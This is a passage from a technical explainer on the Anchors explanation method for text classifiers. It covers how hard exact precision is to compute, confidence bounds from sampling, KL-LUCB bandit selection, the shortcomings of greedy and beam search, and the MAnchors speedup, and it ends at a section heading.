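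Lopardo and colleagues compared the default code, which takes these shortcuts, with empirical Anchors on five types of classifier, measuring overlap as in their BERT experiment. For the two simplest types, a fixed word rule and a decision tree, the overlap was 1.00 on both restaurant and Yelp reviews. For the other three, it was between 0.87 and 0.93 on the short restaurant reviews but only between 0.68 and 0.75 on the much longer Yelp reviews. The experiment took about half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on the Yelp reviews. For short texts, the code returns nearly the same anchor as the objective defines. For long ones, the anchor often contains different words. The missing third filter is one possible reason, but the code also skips most candidates, and both procedures rely on random samples.

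Lopardo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, small errors in estimated precision don't change which anchor is selected. At ε = 0.05, the choice stays the same if the selected anchor has a precision of at least 0.9875, every other valid anchor of the same length has at most 0.9625, and every estimate is off by less than 0.0125. The tolerance must also be reduced by the size of the largest error, because otherwise a shorter anchor with a true precision of 0.945 could get an estimate of 0.951 and be selected instead of the correct one. In the three-word example, {great, tasty} meets these conditions at ε = 0.05, because its precision is 1 and no other anchor of length 2 qualifies. At ε = 0.25, {great} and {tasty} are exactly tied, so the choice between them would be random even with perfect estimates.

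## Why exact precision cannot be computed in general

Lopardo and colleagues treat an anchor's exact precision as unknown for real documents, because nobody can compute the probability in general. The precision of every anchor can be worked out by hand for a three-word review, but a real document has too many altered texts. Someone who can only submit texts to the classifier cannot safely skip any of the altered texts. Even full access to the model's internals often doesn't help, because the remaining task is a counting problem with no known fast method.

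### The number of altered texts

With u free words, UNK replacement produces 2^u equally likely altered texts, so

Prec(A) = (number of altered texts that keep the class) / 2^u.

Reviews in the restaurant collection average 11 words. For a review of that length, a one-word anchor leaves ten free words and therefore 1,024 altered texts, which most classifiers can label in seconds. The altered texts for every anchor come from the same 2^11 = 2,048 versions of the review, in which each word is either kept or removed. Labeling these versions once and storing the results is enough to compute the exact precision of all 2,047 possible anchors.

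For a review of 133 words, the average in the Yelp sample, a three-word anchor leaves 2^130 altered texts, or about 1.4 × 10^39. A computer that labelled a billion texts per second would need about 4 × 10^22 years. Enumeration is impractical even for much shorter texts. At a thousand texts per second, labelling every altered text takes about 17 minutes with 20 words outside the anchor, 12 days with 30 and 35 years with 40.

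If the classifier uses only word counts, repeated words slightly reduce the number of cases to check. "Food is very very very very good!" has 128 versions but only 40 different sets of counts, because it makes no difference which of the four "very"s are missing. In the Yelp sample, each distinct word in a review appears about 1.5 times on average. A review of 133 words then has roughly 89 distinct words, which still leaves at least 2^89 sets of counts, or more than 10^26.

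### Why a black box requires every query

Suppose an anchor leaves ten free words, which gives 1,024 altered texts. The classifier has labelled 1,023 of them and kept its prediction on 980. The precision is either 980/1,024 or 981/1,024, depending on the last text. The existing labels do not determine which, because two classifiers could agree on the first 1,023 texts and disagree on the last. With u free words, one unlabelled text leaves a gap of 2^(−u) between the two possible values. A method that relies only on queries therefore needs all 2^u of them to guarantee an exact answer.

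Anchors only has to determine whether the precision reaches the threshold, so it can stop before querying every altered text. With 1,024 altered texts and a threshold of 0.95, a rule qualifies if at least 973 texts keep the original class. Proving that a rule qualifies therefore takes at least 973 queries, and proving that it fails takes at least 52. With 130 free words, even proving that it fails takes at least about 7 × 10^37 queries.

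This argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Most classifiers treat similar texts similarly, but a neural network may have learned an exception for a particular combination of words. A user who sees only the network's outputs cannot rule that out.

### Counting with the model in full view

Someone who can inspect the model may be able to compute precision without listing the perturbed texts. For the earlier classifier that requires both "not" and "bad", the precision of {bad} is 0.5 however long the text is, because the result depends only on the coin flip that decides whether "not" is kept. Whether such shortcuts exist for every model of a given type is a question in computational complexity theory.

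In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and FP is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or another object.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as counting how many choices make the formula true. PP contains the problems of deciding only whether a majority do, such as whether more than half of the choices make the formula true. NP^PP contains the problems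 of deciding whether a suitable candidate exists when checking a single candidate is a PP problem.

A string of ones and zeros can record which words of an altered text stay, so computing precision means counting the strings whose texts the classifier still assigns to the original class. Comparing precision with a threshold is a PP-type question, and looking for a short anchor that meets the threshold is an NP^PP-type question.

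The hardness results depend on two unproved assumptions. P ≠ NP means that no polynomial-time method solves SAT, and FP ≠ #P means that none counts a formula's solutions. P ≠ NP implies FP ≠ #P, because a fast way to count solutions would also show whether any exist, so FP ≠ #P is the safer assumption.

| Type of model | Exact precision of a given rule | Finding the shortest rule | Assumption behind the search result |
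|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuit | hard | hard, even approximately | FP ≠ #P for the exact answer, P ≠ NP for approximation |
| Linear model | hard | hard exactly, fast if the threshold may shift slightly | FP ≠ #P |
| Decision tree | fast | hard, even approximately | P ≠ NP for the exact answer, a stronger assumption for approximation |

### Circuits and neural networks

A Boolean circuit computes its answer from zeros and ones using the operations AND, OR and NOT. Neural networks can reproduce such circuits, so a problem that is hard for circuits in general is also hard for neural networks in general.

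Checking even a single rule is hard. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether the probability for a given set of features reaches the threshold is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PP. The paper notes that this probability is what Anchors calls precision.

Finding the shortest rule adds a search to the problem of computing precision. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study τ-sufficient sets, which are sets of features that preserve the prediction with probability at least τ when held fixed. They ask whether, for a given circuit and input, there is a τ-sufficient set of at most k features. For 1/2 ≤ τ < 1, this question is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in that class.

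Their proof starts from the NP^PP-complete problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the other variables make the formula true. An anchor can only hold a feature at its current value, so the proof gives each of the k variables a double with the opposite value. Holding the original fixed stands for setting the variable to 0, and holding the double fixed stands for setting it to 1.

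The theorem leaves out τ = 1 because checking a rule is a different kind of task at that threshold. A single altered text with a different class refutes a rule that allows no exceptions. At τ = 0.95, which allows some exceptions to keep anchors short, one such text does not refute the rule, and the checker has to know how many there are.

Accepting a rule that is only fairly short doesn't help in general. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this by encoding a SAT problem in a classifier, and their construction is easy to adapt to text. For a formula with 20 variables, each variable is assigned nine words, and the classifier treats the variable as true only if all nine are present. If the words are free, they all survive the coin flips with probability only 1/512, so the variable is nearly always false unless the anchor contains its words. Choosing an anchor therefore amounts to choosing which variables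 are true.

The classifier returns "positive" if the formula is true, or if all the words on a separate list of 10,000 are present. The original text contains every word, so its class is positive. If some choice of values makes the formula true, an anchor can consist of the words for the true variables. This anchor has at most 180 words and a precision of at least 1 − 20/512, or about 0.96. If no choice works, the classifier returns "positive" only when every word on the list is present. Leaving even one of those words out of the anchor halves its precision to 0.5, so the shortest valid anchor has 10,000 words.

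Suppose a fast algorithm always found a valid anchor at most 50 times as long as the shortest. It would return at most 9,000 words in the first case and at least 10,000 in the second, so we could tell from the length whether the formula has a solution. The general theorem is that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an anchor within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest length, for any α between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features. Returning the whole text already achieves a factor of d, so the theorem rules out almost any useful guarantee.

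Nobody would train a sentiment model that behaves like this. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that they analyse the worst case, and that people regularly solve problems that are NP-hard in general. Their theorems rule out a fast method that works for every circuit, but computing precision for a particular trained model may be much easier.

### Linear models

Exact precision is hard to compute even for a linear classifier, which adds up a score for each word present and compares the total with a cutoff. The precision depends on how many combinations of free words bring the total above the cutoff, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* cites a 2020 proof that computing this number exactly is #P-hard. Therefore, no polynomial-time method can find the length of the shortest τ-sufficient set unless FP = #P.

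Exact precision is hard to compute because the scores have many digits. If the scores are small whole numbers, it is enough to keep a table of how many combinations reach each total. Suppose a text has 130 free words with whole-number scores between −100 and 100. Every total lies between −13,000 and 13,000, so the table has 26,001 entries. Updating it once per word takes about 3.4 million additions, which a computer can do in well under a second, even though there are 2^130 possible texts. With the long decimals of a trained model, the number of different totals can double with every word, making the table as large as the list of texts. Rounding the scores keeps the table small, but the result is then exact only for the rounded model.

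A method whose running time depends on the size of the numbers in this way runs in *pseudo-polynomial* time. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives such a method for naive Bayes classifiers, which score a class by adding the logarithms of probabilities. The method finds rules whose precision drops below the threshold if any single feature is removed.

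The search is much easier for linear models than for circuits, because it is clear which words to try first. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* uses this in an algorithm that allows the threshold to shift by a small margin:

1. Pick a new threshold at random within the margin around τ.
2. Rank the words by how strongly they support the prediction.
3. Find the smallest k for which the top k words reach the new threshold, using binary search and estimating each precision from random samples.

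Binary search works here because, under fair coin flips, adding the next word in the ranking never lowers the true precision. For a 133-word text, the search tests only about eight anchors. An estimate leads to a wrong decision only if the true precision is very close to the threshold, which is unlikely because the threshold is drawn at random.

Suppose a user wants a threshold of 0.95 but would accept 0.93. With high probability, running the algorithm at 0.94 with a margin of 0.01 gives a rule with a precision of at least 0.93 that is no longer than the shortest rule at 0.95. The paper argues that a bank customer would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. A bank that has promised 95% can run the algorithm at a slightly higher threshold, but for some linear models even a small increase makes the shortest rule longer by a factor close to the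 square root of d.

The algorithm also requires the model's weights, which a black-box user doesn't have. It is slow for demanding settings. According to the paper, 500 features, a margin of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure already require a lot of computation.

Lopardo and colleagues instead approximate the precision. The total score of an altered text is a sum of many independent contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve, and a standard formula gives the approximate precision. The approximation matched their simulations well, even for short texts, but the error bound they proved is much weaker. In the best case, where all words have equal weight and appear equally often, the bound is 7.15/√d for a text with d distinct words, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require more than half a million distinct words.

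### Decision trees

Precision is easy to compute for a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "good" is present, and follows the answers to a leaf that gives the class. Each answer to a question about a free word has probability 1/2, and the answer to a question about an anchor word is certain. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and adding the probabilities of the leaves with the right class gives the precision.

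The earlier classifier that returns "positive" for "good", or for "not" together with "bad", fits in a tree with four leaves. For a text that contains each word once, the calculation for the anchor {bad} looks like this:

| Path | Class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "good" present | positive | 1/2 |
| "good" absent, "not" absent | negative | 1/4 |
| "good" absent, "not" present, "bad" present | positive | 1/4 |
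| "good" absent, "not" present, "bad" absent | negative | 0 |

The precision is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. The amount of work depends on the size of the tree, so a 200-word text would take the same four lines.

Yet *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that, for any fixed threshold above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest rule for all trees unless P = NP. Computing a rule's precision and finding the shortest rule are therefore separate problems. With a tree, any proposed anchor can be checked quickly, but there may be an enormous number to check. The ranking shows which anchors to try for a linear model, but their exact precision is hard to compute.

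An obvious way to search is to start with the whole text and remove words one at a time as long as the rule still passes. At τ = 1, this always ends with a rule that has no unnecessary words. Below 1, it can stop while unnecessary words remain. The same paper shows this with a tree over three features, which can be read as words. The model returns "positive" unless exactly two of the three words are present, and the text has all three. The rule with all three words has a precision of 1. Removing any one word lowers the precision to 1/2, but removing all three lowers it only to 5/8. At a threshold of 5/8, the search therefore stops immediately with all three words, although a rule with no words would pass. The paper proves that when the threshold is part of the input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rule without unnecessary words unless P = NP.

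*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) extends the result to approximation. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a few features give a tree nearly perfect precision or whether even a very low precision requires almost all of them. The theorem assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in *quasi-polynomial* time, such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is enough for the result on exact search. The proof needs the stronger assumption because it turns a SAT-like problem into a tree of quasi-polynomial size.

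The shortest rule is easier to find for some decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives a polynomial-time method for trees in which each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For monotone trees, in which adding a word can never turn a positive prediction negative, there is a fast way to find a rule without unnecessary words. A sentiment tree that handles "not" properly usually isn't monotone, since adding "not" to "good" should be able to reverse the prediction. Izza and colleagues (2022) use a weaker guarantee, requiring only that no single feature can be dropped. They can find such a rule in polynomial time for any decision tree, and in their experiments, usually no larger group of features could be dropped either.

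### Where exact values are available

Enumeration gives exact values for texts of up to about 20 words. For longer texts, exact values require a model whose structure makes counting easy.

The simplest such models only check whether certain words are present. For example, suppose the classifier above is given a 133-word review that contains "good" twice and "not" and "bad" once each. With the anchor {not}, the prediction changes only if both occurrences of "good" and the one "bad" disappear, which happens with probability 1/8, so the precision is 0.875. The other 129 words have no effect. Lopardo and colleagues derive exact formulas for this classifier and for classifiers that require every word in a list. For the latter, the precision is a product with one factor for each listed word outside the anchor. More generally, a model that checks only k distinct words requires considering 2^k combinations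 of present and absent words, however long the text is. With 20 such words, that is about a million.

Some logical circuits also allow fast counting. Izza and colleagues describe a family in which the parts joined by AND share no features and the parts joined by OR can never be true together, so probabilities can be multiplied at each AND and added at each OR. Ordinary neural networks do not have this structure.

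All of these calculations depend on D as well as on the classifier. They work because each word stays or goes independently, with a known probability, and because UNK adds no new words. Using a language model to choose replacement words breaks both conditions. Even for a classifier that only checks for "good", calculating precision now requires the probability that the language model inserts "good" somewhere. That probability changes with the anchor, the other blanks and, if the language model fills them one at a time, the words it has already inserted. The coin-flip formulas no longer apply, and the language model is a large neural network with no simple formula to replace them.

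Enumeration also fails. If each free word can stay or become any of 500 candidates, an 11-word review with a one-word anchor has up to 501^10 altered texts, or about 10^27, compared with 1,024 under UNK replacement. These texts are no longer equally likely, so each needs its own probability. Exact precision is still trivial to compute in a few cases. For example, if the classifier returns "positive" whenever "good" is present, {good} has precision 1 under any replacement method.

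### Exact values and estimates

Despite these obstacles, one can estimate precision from a random sample of altered texts. The estimate's accuracy depends on the size of the sample, not on 2^u. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* explains that the hardness lies in computing the probability to within about 2^(−d). For a 133-word text, this means about 40 correct decimal places, far more than anyone needs to decide whether to rely on a rule.

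Sampling fails when the precision is exactly at the threshold or very close to it. In the earlier three-word review, {great} meets a threshold of 0.75 exactly, but estimates of its precision will fall on either side of 0.75 however large the sample is. Wäldchen and colleagues handle such cases by accepting either answer for rules that miss the threshold by less than a chosen gap. A moderate random sample is then enough to check any single rule, even for circuits.

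Finding the shortest rule is still hard when precision is estimated by sampling. In the construction with 10,000 extra words, an anchor that leaves out one word from the list has a precision of 0.5 when the formula has no solution, and a small sample is enough to distinguish this from 0.95. Checking a proposed anchor there takes little computation, but finding one close to the shortest still requires solving the SAT problem. A practical algorithm can therefore replace exact precision with estimates with little loss, but it also has to skip most possible anchors, and it cannot guarantee that the one it returns is the shortest.

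## How precision is estimated and the rule is found

The software estimates a rule's precision by drawing altered texts with the anchor's words held fixed, running the classifier on each, and calculating the fraction that keep the original class. If 190 of 200 altered texts keep it, the estimate is 0.95. According to *MAnchors*, this sampling takes most of the method's running time. To limit the sampling, the algorithm tests only a small share of the possible rules and draws no more texts for each than the decision requires.

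### How far the average can be off

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sample average is far from the true value. For any error t,

P(|estimate − Prec(A)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The inequality requires only that the draws are independent and that each scores 0 or 1. Neither the length of the text nor the type of classifier appears in it. Take an error of 0.0125, the limit in the stability result described earlier, and a confidence of 95%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

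n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.0125²) ≈ 11,800 samples for one rule.

Halving the error would take four times as many samples, about 47,200. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% instead would take only about 19,200.

For a precise rule, 11,800 samples is far more than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible precision, including 0.5, where the scores vary most. When the true precision is near 0.95, most scores are 1, so their average becomes accurate with fewer samples. The normal approximation then gives about 1,170 samples for the same error and confidence.

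But a search compares many rules, and a bad estimate for any of them can change the result. Lopardo and colleagues cover this case in their Proposition 3. A text with b words has fewer than 2^b possible anchors. The probability that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is less than 2^(b+1)e^(−2nt²). For an 11-word text, keeping this below 0.05 at t = 0.0125 takes about 36,200 samples per rule. That is only about three times as many as a single rule would need on its own, even though there are 2,047 rules. Each additional word adds about 2,200 samples per rule, so a 133-word review needs about 307,000 per rule.

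The number of rules is a much bigger problem than the number of samples per rule. Testing all 2,047 rules for the 11-word text with 36,200 samples each takes about 74 million calls to the classifier, while the exact calculation described earlier takes only 2,048. The 133-word review has about 10^40 rules. Searching this way is impractical, but Lopardo and colleagues use the proposition to justify studying exact precision in their theory.

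### What the confidence parameter promises

In the 2018 condition P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, the probability refers to the rule A that the algorithm returns. This rule is random because the algorithm chooses it using a sample of randomly altered texts, and a different sample can lead to a different choice. The precision of any particular rule is fixed, so the condition does not give the probability that a particular rule meets the threshold. For example, if the true precision of {not, bad} is 0.93, the claim that its precision is at least 0.95 is false, however many texts are sampled.

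The probability therefore refers to repeated runs. If someone explained the same prediction a thousand times with fresh samples and δ = 0.05, at most about 50 runs should return a rule whose true precision is below τ. The 2018 paper sets both the threshold τ and the confidence 1 − δ to 0.95 by default, but τ is a share of altered texts and 1 − δ is a share of runs.

Alibi users won't normally see this variation. The library sets the random seed to 0 by default, so a second run on the same text draws the same samples and returns the same rule. Rerunning with a few different seeds is an easy way to check whether the anchor depends on chance.

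### Adding one word at a time

Ribeiro and colleagues considered generating one very large collection of altered texts and applying existing rule-learning methods to it. They rejected the idea because text has so many possible features that the collection would have to be enormous. Instead, the simpler of their two algorithms builds a single rule step by step:

1. Start with the empty rule, which holds no words fixed.
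2. Form one candidate for each remaining word by adding that word to the current rule.
3. Find the candidate with the highest precision and make it the current rule.
4. Draw more samples until it is clear whether the current rule meets the threshold. If it does, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never goes back. For a 133-word review, it considers 133 + 132 + 131 = 396 candidates to find a three-word anchor. An exhaustive search that stops at the first length with a valid rule would have to check every rule up to that length, which is 392,217 candidates for three words.

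Seldon's source code for Alibi reuses samples to save some further calls to the classifier. It first draws 100 altered texts with no words held fixed. Any given word remains in about half of them, and under UNK replacement those texts are valid samples for the rule that holds that word fixed. Every one-word candidate therefore starts with about 50 labelled texts, without any extra calls. When the search adds a second word, each new candidate reuses the current rule's samples that still contain the added word.

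### Choosing the next word with few samples

Step 3 compares candidate rules whose true precision is unknown. Drawing 11,800 texts for each would be wasteful, since a few dozen are often enough to show that a word is useless. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines where each arm pays out with its own unknown probability. Each candidate rule is an arm, and pulling it means drawing one altered text and checking whether the classifier keeps its prediction.

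In the best-known version of the problem, a player wants to win as much as possible while learning. Kaufmann (2014), in *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure*, contrasts this with *pure exploration*, where only the final choice matters. Her example is a medical trial, where a doctor might want to cure as many of the trial's patients as possible, or to identify the best treatment with high confidence and use it from then on. Anchors does pure exploration, because sampling a bad candidate does no harm beyond using a call to the classifier.

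The algorithm, KL-LUCB, comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. LUCB stands for lower and upper confidence bounds, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two arms that pay out with probabilities p and q, the divergence is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

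The divergence d(p, q) is 0 when p = q and grows as p and q move apart. If a candidate has an average score of p after n samples, its upper bound is the largest q for which n × d(p, q) ≤ β, and its lower bound is the smallest such q. A larger β gives wider, more cautious bounds. Kaufmann uses β = ln(k₁Kt^α/δ), where K is the number of candidates (arms), t is the current round, and k₁ and α are constants. The bounds therefore widen slightly with more candidates or rounds, since both create more chances for error.

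The KL bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's for rules with high precision. Suppose 95 of 100 altered texts keep their class, and β is 2.3. The KL bounds are 0.889 and 0.984. The Hoeffding bounds for the same β are 0.843 and 1.057, and the upper one is above 1, the highest precision a rule can have.

KL-LUCB uses the bounds to decide where to sample next:

1. Find the leader, which is the candidate with the highest average so far.
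2. Among the others, find the challenger, which is the candidate with the highest upper bound.
3. If the challenger's upper bound is above the leader's lower bound by no more than η, stop and choose the leader.
4. Otherwise, draw new samples for the leader and the challenger only, and return to step 1.

A candidate with few samples can become the challenger even if it doesn't have the second-highest average, because its interval is wide.

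When the loop stops, the chosen rule A satisfies P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − η) ≥ 1 − δ, where A* is the candidate with the highest true precision. The slack η is necessary because two candidates can be equally good. Take "This movie is not bad" and the classifier that requires both "not" and "bad". In the first round, {not} and {bad} both have a precision of 0.5, and the other three words have 0.25. Without slack, the algorithm could go on sampling {not} and {bad} indefinitely, since neither is better. With Alibi's formulas and an η of 0.15, it stops after roughly 1,400 samples each if the two averages stay level. An η of 0.10 raises this to about 3,300. (The sentence has only 32 versions under UNK replacement, but the software samples anyway.)

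Concentrating on two arms saves many draws. Kaufmann shows a run in which the algorithm looks for the best three of six arms. The two arms on either side of the cutoff received 346 and 330 draws, while the two furthest from it received 58 and 72. The main alternative, racing, samples all remaining arms equally and eliminates those that are clearly good or clearly bad. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two strategies and found strong evidence in favor of choosing which arms to sample over sampling them equally.

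Some comparisons take many samples with any algorithm. Kaufmann proves that the expected number of draws grows with ln(1/δ) and rises as the arms on either side of the cutoff get closer together. She also gives a lower bound of the same kind for every algorithm that identifies the best arms with the same confidence. In a long review where many words have about the same effect, a search without slack would need a huge number of samples to rank them. The slack avoids this, but the search sometimes chooses a slightly worse word as a result.

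### Accepting or rejecting the current rule

KL-LUCB finds the most precise candidate, but its precision may still be below the threshold τ. In the 2018 paper, the algorithm therefore samples the chosen rule until the lower bound on its precision is above τ or the upper bound is below τ.

The number of samples needed depends on how close the true precision is to the threshold. With β = ln(1/0.05), about 3, a rule whose average stays at 0.97 needs around 610 samples to clear a threshold of 0.95, while a rule at 0.951 needs around 280,000. For a rule at exactly 0.95, sampling may never determine whether it meets the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in separating two candidates and suggest a larger slack or a maximum number of samples.

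Alibi avoids these long runs with a looser test. It accepts a rule if the average is at least 0.95 and the lower bound is above 0.90. At an average of 0.95, this takes about 140 samples instead of an unlimited number. If a rule's average is below 0.95, the code draws more samples only if the upper bound reaches 1.00. Once one altered text has changed class, the upper bound stays below 1.00, so in practice the code immediately rejects the rule and adds another word.

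The looser test gives a weaker guarantee because the lower confidence bound only has to exceed 0.90, and only the sample average has to reach 0.95. Suppose a rule's true precision is 0.93 and the software checks it once, with 200 samples. About one time in six, the average is at least 0.95, which also puts the lower bound above 0.90. The rule then passes, and the user sees a reported precision of 0.95 or more. The bound is also meant for a single check at a fixed sample size, but the code may check again after every batch of 100 samples, and the search repeats the test at every rule length. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the search can therefore exceed δ.

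A user who needs to be confident that the returned rule's precision is at least 0.95 can estimate it again on a fresh sample of a few thousand texts. These texts weren't used to choose the rule, so the ordinary calculation for a single rule applies to the new estimate.

### Keeping several candidates

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues used a beam search in all their experiments. It keeps the B most precise candidates of each length, rather than just one, and extends each of them by one word. KL-LUCB can also choose these B candidates. It compares the weakest of them with the strongest candidate outside the group, and it stops when their bounds overlap by no more than η.

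When several rules pass the precision test, beam search keeps the one with the largest coverage. It then discards every candidate whose coverage is no larger than that rule's, since adding words to a candidate can only lower its coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain. Under UNK replacement, this happens right after the first length at which a valid rule appears, because every longer rule has lower coverage.

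Alibi supports beam search, but its defaults for text are different from the settings in the paper.

| Setting | 2018 experiments | Alibi default for text |
|---|---|---|
| Required precision τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Candidates kept at each length (B) | 10 | 1 |
| Slack η | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Confidence parameter δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| End of search | no candidate with larger coverage remains | first valid rule |

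With these defaults, coverage does not affect which rule the code chooses, because the code never has a second valid rule to compare. It still estimates and reports coverage, so readers could mistakenly think the code had maximised it.

Stopping early does no harm under UNK replacement. With the similarity or language-model options, two rules of the same length can differ in coverage, and the default search returns whichever one it reaches first, even if the other has higher coverage. Under all of these options, keeping only one candidate can make the search miss a shorter rule.

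### How greedy search misses the shortest rule

Suppose a text has ten distinct words, w1 to w10, and a classifier predicts yes if w1 and w2 are both present, or if w3 is present with at least three of w4 to w10. The prediction for the full text is therefore yes. The anchor {w1, w2} has a precision of 1. No single word reaches the default threshold of 0.95, so {w1, w2} is the shortest rule that meets it.

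This example runs the greedy search with exact precision, so sampling error plays no role. If w3 is fixed, the classifier outputs "no" only when w1 or w2 is missing (probability 3/4) and fewer than three of the other seven words remain (probability 29/128). The precision of {w3} is therefore 1 − 3/4 × 29/128, or about 0.830. Fixing w1 gives only 0.693, because w2 is still missing half the time, so the greedy search selects w3.

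| Words in the rule | Greedy choice | Precision | Rule that starts from w1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {w3} | 0.830 | {w1} | 0.693 |
| 2 | {w3, w4} | 0.918 | {w1, w2} | 1 |
| 3 | {w3, w4, w5} | 0.977 | | |

Once w3 is in the rule, adding w1 would raise the precision to 0.887, while adding any of the seven supporting words would raise it to 0.918. The greedy search therefore adds two supporting words, one after the other, and returns a three-word rule with a precision of 0.977. This rule is valid but longer and less precise than {w1, w2}. A beam search of width 2 keeps w3 and either w1 or w2 after the first round, so it finds {w1, w2} in the second round.

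The search goes wrong because w1 and w2 raise precision much more together than separately. Language has many such pairs, including "not" and "bad". In this example, a generous slack could help by accident. The values 0.830 and 0.693 differ by less than 0.15, so the default η allows the software to choose w1, although it will usually choose w3.

A wider beam doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if two particular words are both present or both missing, and the text contains both. The two words together have a precision of 1, but each word in the text has a precision of exactly 0.5 on its own, so the first round can't distinguish the two relevant words from the rest. With 100 distinct words and ties broken at random, the greedy search adds irrelevant words until it picks one of the pair. On average, it returns a rule of about 35 words. A beam of 10 finds the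 two-word rule only about 19% of the time, because one of the pair must be among the ten words it keeps from the first round.

### Comparing the default search with an exhaustive one

These examples are constructed, and real classifiers may rarely behave like them. The earlier comparison between the default code and empirical Anchors gives some idea of how much the shortcuts matter for ordinary models.

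| Classifier | Overlap on restaurant reviews (11 words on average) | Overlap on Yelp reviews (133 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Perceptron | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.75 |

On this measure, the Jaccard index, two-word anchors that share one word score only 1/3, and three-word anchors that share two score 1/2. An average of 0.71 could therefore mean that the two anchors are identical for many reviews and differ by a word or two for a minority.

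Lopardo and colleagues attribute the lower figures on Yelp to instability. On long documents, the default code can return quite different anchors for the same text and model. If so, part of the gap would also appear between two runs of the default code, so the gap doesn't measure how often greedy search misses a shorter rule. Comparing the anchors' lengths would measure this more directly than comparing their words. Because of sampling noise, an anchor can also include words that the classifier ignores.

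Judging by the running times given earlier, the exhaustive procedure is a realistic alternative for short reviews but not for long ones. Lopardo and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length of the document. It also grows when the optimal anchor is longer. For the 133-word review, going from three-word to four-word rules adds more than 12 million candidates.

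### Reusing rules from earlier texts

Even the greedy search is slow when each call to the classifier is slow. Ribeiro and colleagues generated their 2018 explanations in a few seconds to a few minutes each. *MAnchors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports an average of 513 seconds per explanation for a sentiment classifier based on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each call also costs money if the model is behind a paid interface.

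The paper's method, also called MAnchors, starts the search from a rule that it found for a similar text. Whenever it explains a text from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule from the search, with a precision of about 0.8 instead of 0.95. These unfinished rules are shorter and more general, so they are more likely to be useful again. For a new text, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Look for the most similar stored text. If none is similar enough, run the ordinary search and store its intermediate rule.
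2. Otherwise, take the stored rule and replace each of its words with the closest word in the new text.
3. Remove words that contribute little, using a small number of samples.
4. Add words one at a time, as in the ordinary search, until the rule meets the threshold.

For example, the rule {best} from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" can become {nice} for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The search then starts with one word already in the rule.

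On 2,100 film-review comments, the average explanation time for Llama 3 8B fell from 513 to 59 seconds, and the number of samples fell by 87%. The gain was smaller for a random forest, from 32 to 19 seconds, because running that model takes little computation. *MAnchors* also tested Google's Gemma-2-2B, for which explanations became 4.6 times faster on film-review sentences and 2.9 times faster on news articles.

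The rules also became longer. For Llama, the mean length rose by about 24%, from 4.34 to 5.39 words, and mean coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. A borrowed word may not be the one that a fresh search would choose, and the method then has to add more words to reach the threshold. The settings were chosen to maximise speed while keeping the average change in length below 25%, so the increase is close to the limit. An extra word per explanation is a considerable drawback for someone who wants the shortest rule, but it may be acceptable when the alternative is to wait more than eight minutes for each text.

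*MAnchors* uses δ = 0.6, which makes its results harder to interpret. It describes this value as consistent with the Anchors defaults, but the 2018 paper uses 0.05 and Alibi uses 0.1 for text. In the formula P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, a δ of 0.6 requires the returned rule to meet the threshold in only 40% of runs. At one point, *MAnchors* calls δ itself the "high probability" of meeting the threshold, but even on that reading the confidence would be just 60%. In practice, the rules may do much better than this minimum, and *MAnchors* reports nearly identical precision for the two methods. But a stricter δ would require more samples, so a user with δ = 0.05 should not expect times of 513 and 59 seconds.

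### An algorithm with a guarantee on length

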